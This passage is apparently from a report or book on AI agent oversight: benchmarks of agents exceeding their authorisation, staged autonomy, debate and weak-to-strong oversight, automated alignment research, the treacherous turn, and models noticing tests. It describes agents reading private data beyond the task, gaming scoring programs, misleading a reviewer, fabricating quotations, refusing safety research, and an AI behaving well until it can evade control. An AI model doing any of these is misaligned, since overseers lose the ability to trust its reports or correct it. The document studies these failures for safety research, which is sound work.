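Four models each attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software. They overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

Ordinary pressures in the task or its surroundings caused more overreach than malicious instructions planted in the environment (23.5% versus 17.6% in matched tasks). Developers have spent years training models to resist planted instructions, but an agent that overreaches while trying to be helpful may encounter nothing suspicious to resist.

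Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, software, effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, because an agent that asks may be more careful in general. Even so, an agent's own questions may be more useful than a prompt for every action, since there are fewer of them and the user has more reason to read each one.

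The Authorization Drift Benchmark, from Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gives higher figures. Its 648 tasks each have a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. An agent that has to write a follow-up email, for example, has all the contact details it needs, but it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Here are some of the 13 models:

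| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% |

More capable models overreached more, even though this was unnecessary: at least one model finished 86% of the analysed tasks without crossing a boundary. Llama-4-Maverick's low rate is weak evidence of restraint, because it did so little of the work that it seldom had an opportunity to overreach.

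This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no link between completing tasks and overreaching. Three of their four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so there were no weak models to bring the overreach rate down. Among the six models in the Drift Benchmark that completed over 90% of tasks, overreach ranged from 43% to 61%, and the largest model had the lowest rate, so size alone doesn't predict overreach.

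These figures show how often agents overstep on tasks chosen to tempt them, not how often they do so in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if the agent took the bait in at least two of eight trial runs, which removed tasks that caused little or no trouble. AuthorizationBench has a milder version of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed their authorisation on one of them, but all 286 tasks come from cases in which an agent had already gone too far. Including ordinary requests, such as fixing a spelling mistake, would lower the average.

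The most common kind of overreach in the Drift Benchmark was looking at data that the task didn't need, usually in the early or middle part of a run. Permission systems tend to be lenient about this kind of access. In Claude Code, reading a local file doesn't go to the reviewer, though a query to a customer database does because it uses an outside tool.

### Promotion one skill at a time

A company can decide how much autonomy an agent gets for each skill, instead of letting its permissions grow by habit. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent might answer routine questions by itself while a person still approves every contract it drafts. For each skill, the agent first observes, then writes drafts in a sandbox, then prepares work that takes effect only after a person approves it, and finally acts independently under monitoring.

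Once the agent is writing drafts, each further promotion requires all of these:

- people corrected a smaller share of its recent work than they did three review periods earlier;
- that share is below a fixed limit;
- enough of its work passes an automatic quality score, if the company has a reliable one;
- a person authorises the promotion.

Suppose each review period covers 100 email drafts, the limit is 5%, and people corrected 12, 9, 7 and then 4 drafts. If the quality score is also good, the manager may promote the agent. But 4 corrections in 100 are compatible with a true rate of almost 9%, so the company would need longer periods to be sure that the agent meets its limit. Taken literally, the improvement condition also prevents an agent that has never needed a correction from ever being promoted, because zero is not less than zero.

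Demotion is easier than promotion. The system automatically withdraws a level of autonomy if corrections become too frequent or the work becomes too unfamiliar, and a person has to authorise the agent's return to that level.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. If reviewers noticed mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's testers noticed dangerous commands, an agent that got 20% of its drafts wrong would have only 2.7% of them corrected, well under the 5% limit. They recommend occasionally planting mistakes to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

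The pilot tested whether the system could score the quality of its own answers and recover when the subject changed. It didn't test any of these promotion rules. After a change of subject, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. Another language model gave the scores, using 40 to 60 prompts on one body of material.

*Soei* sets out the evidence required at each of its levels:

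| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files | A reliable record of which edits succeeded, and a report to the user on how much work nobody has checked |
| L2 | Hand back work without approval of each step | A check for every claim that something is finished, or a clear warning that there was none |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A record of every hand-over, and checks behind at least 95% of claims |
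| L4 | Merge and release code unattended | Signed records of where each file came from, independent tests of the results, and automatic demotion if they worsen |

These levels, too, are a proposal that nobody has tested. The developers built and tested the part that records evidence, using 45 sessions from one programmer. After allowing for classification errors, they estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check of the final version. The agent also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, and 186 of them had no check between the edit and the claim. The other 42% had a check, far below the 95% that L3 would require.

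Even that 42% is too high, because the prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether the code passed. An agent that runs a test, fails it and declares the job finished still gets credit for checking.

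## Using trusted overseers to check stronger systems

Someone has to judge the agent's work each time before it is trusted to do more. The people who approved dangerous commands and unwanted purchases in the permission studies could have caught most of them by reading more carefully. An office manager who can't program has a harder problem if the agent writes 20,000 lines of accounting software, because she can read every line and still not know whether it will pay the right people.

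### A chain of overseers

One proposal is to give her the help of AI systems that she already has reason to trust. The argument has the form of a mathematical induction, which establishes a claim for every whole number by proving it for the first and then proving that each number passes it on to the next:

- the first overseer, usually a person, is trustworthy;
- if an overseer is trustworthy, the stronger system that it helps to train or check is trustworthy too, and can become the next overseer.

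If both statements are true, trust can extend to systems far stronger than the first overseer. The first overseer is the starting core, and each handover is an expansion step. Researchers have proposed several handover methods, each relying on a different assumption.

| Scheme | What the trusted overseer does | Why the step might work |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Answers the parts of a hard question for a person to combine | People can split hard questions into easier ones |
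| Recursive reward modelling | Helps a person to judge the next system's work | With help, judging work is easier than doing it |
| Debate | Judges an argument between two stronger systems | A false claim is harder to defend than to expose |
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels examples, with some mistakes, for the next system to learn from | The stronger system already understands the task and won't copy every mistake |

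### Splitting the question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, introduced iterated amplification. It starts with a person, *H*, and an untrained model, *X*:

1. *H* splits a question into smaller ones and gives each to a copy of *X*.
2. *H* combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
3. *X* learns to produce that final answer directly.
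4. *H* starts again with the improved *X* and harder questions.

At first *X* answers at random, so it can learn only what *H* can answer alone. Suppose the question is where a card ends up after 16 repetitions of the same shuffle. *H* can ask *X* where the card is after 8 repetitions, then where a card in that position goes after 8 more. Once *X* can answer questions about 8 repetitions, it can learn to answer questions about 16, and then 32.

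Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, including repeated shuffles and finding the distance between two points in a network. *X* learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments showed that a model can learn this way without an outside source of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the place of *H*, so they did not test whether people can split real work into suitable pieces. A contract is harder to split than a shuffle, because whether one clause is acceptable may depend on many others.

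Recursive reward modelling uses the helpers to judge work rather than produce it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training a model on people's judgements and using its predictions as the reward for an agent. In the recursive version, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each trained agent then helps people give feedback on the next one. For the accounting software, one older agent could write tests and another could trace where each payment goes. The manager would judge the software from their reports. If those reports always overlook the same kind of fault, the new agent is rewarded for software that contains it.

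### What debate promises

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) supports the idea with a theorem from the theory of computation.

A judge with limited time can solve only fairly easy problems alone. If one system supplies evidence, the judge can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like the witnesses in certifying programs. A debate with enough rounds lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

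For example, suppose one debater claims that White can force a win in a board game with too many continuations for the judge to examine. The debater names White's best move, the opponent names Black's best reply, and they continue until the game ends. The judge only needs to look at the final position. If the claim is false, a perfect opponent can always find a reply that keeps White from having a forced win, so White doesn't win.

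The theorem requires both debaters to play perfectly, which may take an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another difficulty, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument that the honest debater can't rebut briefly. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which of 100 steps contains the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to avoid this problem.

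### When debate helps a judge

Experiments on debate with language models have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Debate improved the judge's decisions when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings that lacked these conditions, debate had no effect, and the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

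A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by contrast, found that extra rounds helped a judge that was too weak to solve the problems itself. The researchers switched off this judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It stayed accurate longest when it saw an answer, a critique and a reply, and shortest when it saw only the answer.

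These results are compatible, because only the second experiment trained the debaters against the judge. During training, a model can learn what persuades its judge, so the judge needs more protection. The critic learned such tricks too, routinely making up quotations or falsely accusing its opponent of misreading the question instead of criticising the mathematics.

The weakest judges may do better when the models advising them cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger groups of judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers only one pair of advising models.

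Most of these experiments use a weak AI model in place of a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that this substitution matters, so debate may work better with a human judge than the experiments imply. But in a chain of overseers, only the first judge has to be human. The later ones would be weaker AI models, which did worse than humans in that paper.

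### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the overseer will make mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small language models on correct answers and used them to label new examples. They then trained much larger models on those labels. To measure success they defined the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

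The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

They also tested a chain in which each model taught the next larger one, starting with the smallest and passing through two intermediate sizes.

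| Task | Gap recovered by direct training | Effect of a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%; often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers; sometimes over 40% for small gaps | Large improvement |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | None |

The chain helped most in chess, where students learned well from slightly weaker teachers and badly from much weaker ones. On the other tasks, a wider gap between teacher and student did not reduce the share recovered, so smaller steps helped little. The preference task had the worst results, and it matters most for overseeing AI because developers use preference predictions to train chatbots.

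The students also copied their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must make the same mistake in at least 10% of cases. Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by rewarding students for staying confident in their own answers. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also taught the student to overrule its teacher, which helps only when the student is right.

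A student model can outperform its teacher if each has knowledge the other lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a teacher that is right 70% of the time and a student that starts at 60% but reaches 75% after learning from it.

Burns and colleagues warn that their large models may have had an unusually easy task, because the models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the work well. No such text exists for work beyond human ability. Calculating the PGR also requires the correct answers, so a company can't use it as a gate for work that nobody can mark.

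### Agents that improved the method

In April 2026, Anthropic reported using AI agents to look for better weak-to-strong training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

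That figure probably overstates the progress, because the agents could submit unlimited answers to the scoring program. They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. They also found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. When they adapted one of the top methods to Anthropic's production system and a much larger model, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The agents had found real improvements, but these depended heavily on the models and data.

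### How many overseers to use

A developer who wants to oversee a much stronger system has to choose between one large step and several small ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this choice with games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

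1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues then calculated how both ratings changed with the model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. The table shows their estimates for an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

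| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a deliberate hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated five-month story | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have much the best result, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The more encouraging finding is that stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers gained mainly by producing working backdoors more often, and those backdoors were no harder to spot.

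These numbers don't estimate the chance of controlling a real system. The models were current in early 2025 and were playing a part as instructed, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the developer wants to oversee a system 800 points stronger through a chain of *n* equal steps. At each step, the opponent's rating in the game exceeds the overseer's by 800/*n* − 400. The developer succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step.

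| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 6 | 82% | 31% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail, and here four is the best compromise. If ability helps both sides equally and the game strongly favours overseers, the best number is approximately

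(gap in general ability) × ln(10) / 400,

which is 4.6 for a gap of 800. If the two sides are evenly matched at equal ability, or the game favours the opponent, a single step is best because each extra one is another contest that the overseer will probably lose. In Backdoor Code two steps were best for a middle range of gaps.

Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes the steps are independent. They acknowledge that mistakes in a real chain could build up or cancel out.

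### Ten handovers

Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of producing a sound overseer, and the chances are independent. After ten handovers, the chance that all were sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

At this rate, the chance that every handover succeeds falls below half by the fourteenth. For a 90% chance of success over ten handovers, each would need to be about 99% reliable. By the zero-failure calculation used for refunds, showing that level of reliability would take about 300 handovers without a failure, far more than the number of model generations any company has produced.

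The result changes if later overseers can repair earlier mistakes, or if all of them have the same weakness.

| Assumption | All ten overseers are sound | The tenth overseer is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no repair | 60% | 60% |
| Independent errors; each later handover has a 50% chance of repairing a broken chain | 60% | 91% |
| A 5% chance of one flaw that all ten share; no other errors | 95% | 95% |

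With repair, the chance that the latest overseer is sound settles at about 91%, however long the chain becomes. There is still a 40% chance that at least one of the ten was unsound for a while. This may be acceptable if the unsound overseer's mistakes only affected draft reports, but not if it approved something irreversible.

None of the ten overseers can notice a flaw they all share, so their ten approvals are worth no more than one, even though this chain seems the safest because only one thing can go wrong. If the real chance of such a flaw were 30% instead of 5%, the chain would look the same to the overseers. Great Models Think Alike found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, which makes this a realistic worry. The flaw is more likely to be fixed through a check that works differently, such as a human expert, a model with different training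 or a program that tests the result.

### The Löbian obstacle

Developers could avoid these probabilities if an overseer could prove that its successor was sound. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a serious difficulty with this idea. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, explains that they studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which in turn do the same. They called these "tiling agents" because the pattern repeats.

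Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't yet know what they will be. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in *T* for each of them. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove this principle for every action:

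If *T* proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

Löb's theorem makes it impossible for any useful system *T* to prove, for every action, that if *T* proves the action is safe, then it is safe. According to the theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for some statement *P*, then *T* also proves *P*. So if *T* could prove the principle for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including pouring bleach into the coffee machine. If *T* can also prove that pouring the bleach is dangerous, it contradicts itself. A consistent system therefore can't in general certify a successor that relies on the same system.

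The theorem doesn't imply that the successor is unsafe, only that the agent can't establish its safety in this particular way. There are several possible ways round it:

- The successor can use a weaker formal system, which *T* may be able to prove sound. But each generation then has to be weaker than the last, so a chain of ten needs ten levels of strength at the start and must eventually stop.
- The first agent can check each of the successor's proofs as it arrives, as a proof kernel does. It then never needs the general principle, but it has to remain in use, and the successor can act only on claims it can prove.
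- The agents can rely on probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic results showing when agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome will preserve their properties over time.

A version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited memory and time, so limited computing power does not by itself remove the obstacle. The theorem does not directly affect the language models in the experiments above, because they do not prove their successors sound. It matters to anyone who hopes to replace the 95% in the handover calculation with certainty.

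### Handing over alignment research

Several companies want AI to do more and more of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. This would make the chain of overseers part of how they develop each new model. People and the current model would assess whether the next model was safe. If it passed, it would join them in assessing its own successor.

Speed is the main reason to do this. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that building superintelligent AI safely might require a huge amount of work in very little time, especially if AI is also speeding up the development of more capable AI. He concludes that developers should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, despite the many ways it could fail.

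Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models can already write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. It ranks this as the first of four levels of automation.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI can solve problems with a clear score. For each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, five Claude agents spent up to 48 hours designing training methods for a small model. The agents could see their scores on some tests but not on a further, hidden test. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the visible tests. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also scored higher than the untrained model on the hidden test.

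The agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The comparison favours the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tried an actual handover from a weaker model to a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

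This is good evidence that a slightly weaker model can do a useful part of the work, but weaker evidence that it could be trusted to decide whether its successor is safe. People had chosen the ten failures and the scoring method, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. A dangerous behavior outside the ten would not have affected the score. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more cautious and describes the result better.

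A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiments (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but the 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

### Mistakes that nobody intended

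Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that staged handover could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They distinguish tasks with clear success criteria, such as writing code for an experiment, from tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding what a test of honesty implies about real-world behaviour could be a task of the second kind.

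Training on human approval teaches an AI to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly those people miss. Some may be unlike any a human would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being studied that it is being tested. An AI can also produce far more research than people have time to check.

Even correct research can lead to the wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't working towards a hidden goal. Suppose a safe model would always pass each paper's test, while a dangerous one would pass half the time. If the papers are independent and the initial chance of danger was 50%, ten passes reduce it to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 20% chance that it is false in a way that would let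 a dangerous model pass every test. Ten passes then reduce the chance of danger only to about 17%.

Debate and the other schemes may not solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate normally splits a claim into the steps of a logical argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain results that depend on one another. The judge still has to decide how much each result matters.

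In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after further experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, however, the next test may be its release. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* draws the same contrast with research on making AI more capable, where developers can usually try an idea and measure the result without much danger.

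The case studies in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* show that people already have trouble checking this kind of work. Each automated run at the research organisation Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly or raised the score while missing the purpose of the task.

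*Alignment is not solved* gives a more optimistic view, suggesting that developers could let models try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and ask for several replications of each. Even if people still had to choose what to study, automating the engineering would let them get much more done. Replication protects well against lucky results, but less well against an assumption that every copy of the model shares. If the same model repeats all ten imaginary papers, the chance of danger stays at about 17%.

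In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. The study provides little evidence about unintentional mistakes, which need a different kind of test.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test a weaker overseer. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that is too hard for them but that an expert can mark. Or agents could continue a real research project that finished after their training data ends, so the researchers already know how it turned out. Either test would show how often the overseer approves a convincing mistake, and a company could require a low rate before handing over more of the research.

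## When good behaviour at low stakes may not predict the next step

An overseer that catches every planted mistake in a test may still let one through when the approval is real. The same doubt applies to any system with a good record. A bookkeeper who plans to rob the pension fund will keep perfect accounts for years if that is how she gets control of it. An AI system that can tell when little is at stake could likewise behave well to gain more control, and its developers would see only a clean record.

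### Cashing in on a reputation

Economists studied this problem long before it came up in AI. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. That person can show reliability only by acting reliably, for instance by giving accurate information. An enemy can do this as well as a friend can, and so has a reason to be useful for a while. Sobel also describes when an enemy benefits from exploiting the trust this builds. For the bookkeeper, that is once the money within reach is worth more to her than everything she could still gain by staying trusted.

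The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*. He imagines driverless trucks and military robots that have fewer accidents as they become smarter, which leads people to conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox and let it out because it behaves better with every improvement. But the system was cooperating only because it was weak, and once nobody can stop it, it pursues its own aims. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for this shift, after which making an AI smarter makes it more dangerous instead of safer.

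A company that has lost its pension fund can at least dismiss the bookkeeper and warn other employers, but in Bostrom's story nobody gets the chance to act on what they learned.

No amount of good behaviour can count against the possibility of a treacherous turn. By the same argument, every chatbot in use today might be waiting for a chance to misbehave. People therefore have to judge how likely a treacherous turn is from something other than an AI's record.

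### What 10,000 clean actions can show

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent would misbehave above some stake but never below it, and a 90% chance that the agent is sound. It then watches 10,000 low-stakes actions, and all of them are clean. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is the bad kind is now

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10%.

Both kinds of agent were certain to produce this record, so the company can't use it to tell them apart, and the figure would still be 10% after a million clean actions.

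Now suppose the bad kind would also slip in 1% of low-stakes actions. Its chance of getting through 500 of them without a slip is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66%. After 500 clean actions, the company's 10% falls to

(0.1 × 0.0066) / (0.1 × 0.0066 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07%.

The value of a clean record depends on how often a bad system would fail early:

| How often the bad kind slips at low stakes | Chance that the agent is bad after 500 clean actions | After 10,000 clean actions |
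|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.3% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.07% | Practically zero |

The company doesn't know which row it is in. If it splits its 10% equally between a bad agent that never slips and one that slips once in 100 actions, 500 clean actions reduce the total to about 5.3%, and further clean actions hardly change it. By then the careless agent would almost certainly have slipped, so nearly all the remaining danger comes from the careful one.

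Failures are more informative than good behaviour. Suppose a sound agent slips once in 1,000 actions and a bad one once in 100. A single slip then raises the chance that the agent is bad from 10% to about 53%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a similar warning, but also that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement is weaker evidence than the warning, because a model might cheat less only where it expects someone to check.

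### When starting small exposes a bad partner

These calculations assume a bad agent with fixed habits. A partner who chooses when to betray will consider how fast the stakes are rising, so the other side has some influence over the timing.

Suppose a clerk can steal whatever is in the account this month but will then lose the job. Each month the balance grows by a factor *g*, and the clerk has a probability *d* of still being in the job a month later. Leaving wages aside, waiting pays if

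*g* × *d* > 1.

If *d* is 0.9 and the balance doubles every month, the product is 1.8, so a dishonest clerk waits until the balance stops growing before stealing. If the balance grows by 5% a month, the product is 0.945, so the clerk steals at once, while the account is still small. With *d* at 0.9, growth below about 11% a month exposes a dishonest clerk early, and faster growth only delays the theft. Wages make waiting more attractive, so in practice growth would have to be slower still to expose the clerk early.

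*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) analyses a partnership in which two partners, each unsure about the other, jointly set the stakes. In the most efficient arrangements, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time, and bad partners soon reveal themselves. Two good partners can then cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

Good and bad partners separate more slowly in Watson's related work from 1999, which applies a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate their plan. A company with an AI agent can always renegotiate. If the first month goes well, managers will want to raise the limits ahead of schedule, and a bad partner who expects this has a reason to wait before misbehaving.

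Raising the stakes slowly doesn't always expose a bad agent. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* studies an employer and an agent, who may be good or bad, over three periods. If the opening stakes are high enough, a bad agent has no reason to build a reputation and takes what it can. That would show the employer that the agent is bad, but an employer who starts out doubtful won't hire anyone on those terms. The employer does best by starting small and raising the stakes gradually, even though this gives a bad agent a reason to behave for a while. The employer still benefits from that good behaviour. Two years of accurate bookkeeping are useful even from someone who plans to steal in the third, as long as the employer doesn't treat them as proof of honesty.

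### Experiments with rising stakes

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had people play the game twice and varied how much of the money was at stake in each round. They assume that some people will cooperate on principle if their opponent is likely enough to do the same. Cooperation can then increase if the stakes are larger in the second round than in the first, "but not too much larger". One possible reason for the limit is that if nearly all the money is in the second round, even a selfish player will cooperate in the first, so first-round cooperation doesn't show which players are selfish.

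Other experiments support gradual steps less directly. In a coordination game, groups did better at high stakes when the stakes had risen gradually than when they had started high or jumped from low to high after a few rounds. But nobody in such a game gains by cheating partners who cooperate, so the result shows how honest people learn to rely on each other and is little evidence about catching a cheat. An investment game experiment published in 2008 had mixed results, though people who could choose seemed to prefer building trust in small increments.

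These results depend on two conditions that may not hold for an AI system. The first is that small stakes tempt a bad partner. A dishonest clerk wants €50 for the same reason as €50,000, but an agent whose hidden aim requires control of a data centre has no use for a false refund. The second is that the bad partner is impatient. Bostrom points out that an AI could accept being shut down if it expects its successor to pursue similar aims, so even a model that its developer will replace in six months may be willing to wait.

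### Models that notice tests

A system can hold back at low stakes only if it can tell when the stakes are low, and current models often suspect that they are in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

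In a narrower measurement by Anthropic, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 as finding that 43% of the model's transcripts reached that threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

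These numbers don't show whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse. A model that suspects a test might check its arithmetic twice, or leave alone a password it would otherwise have used. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. An honest cashier knows about the camera above the till but would handle the money the same way without it. A model that always suspects a test, even in real work, also can't use the suspicion to choose when to misbehave. The danger is a model that can confidently recognise some real opportunities and acts differently in those. Testers can't easily rule this out, because they can't give an untrusted model a real chance to do serious harm, so any safe test differs in at least one respect from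 the situation it represents.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

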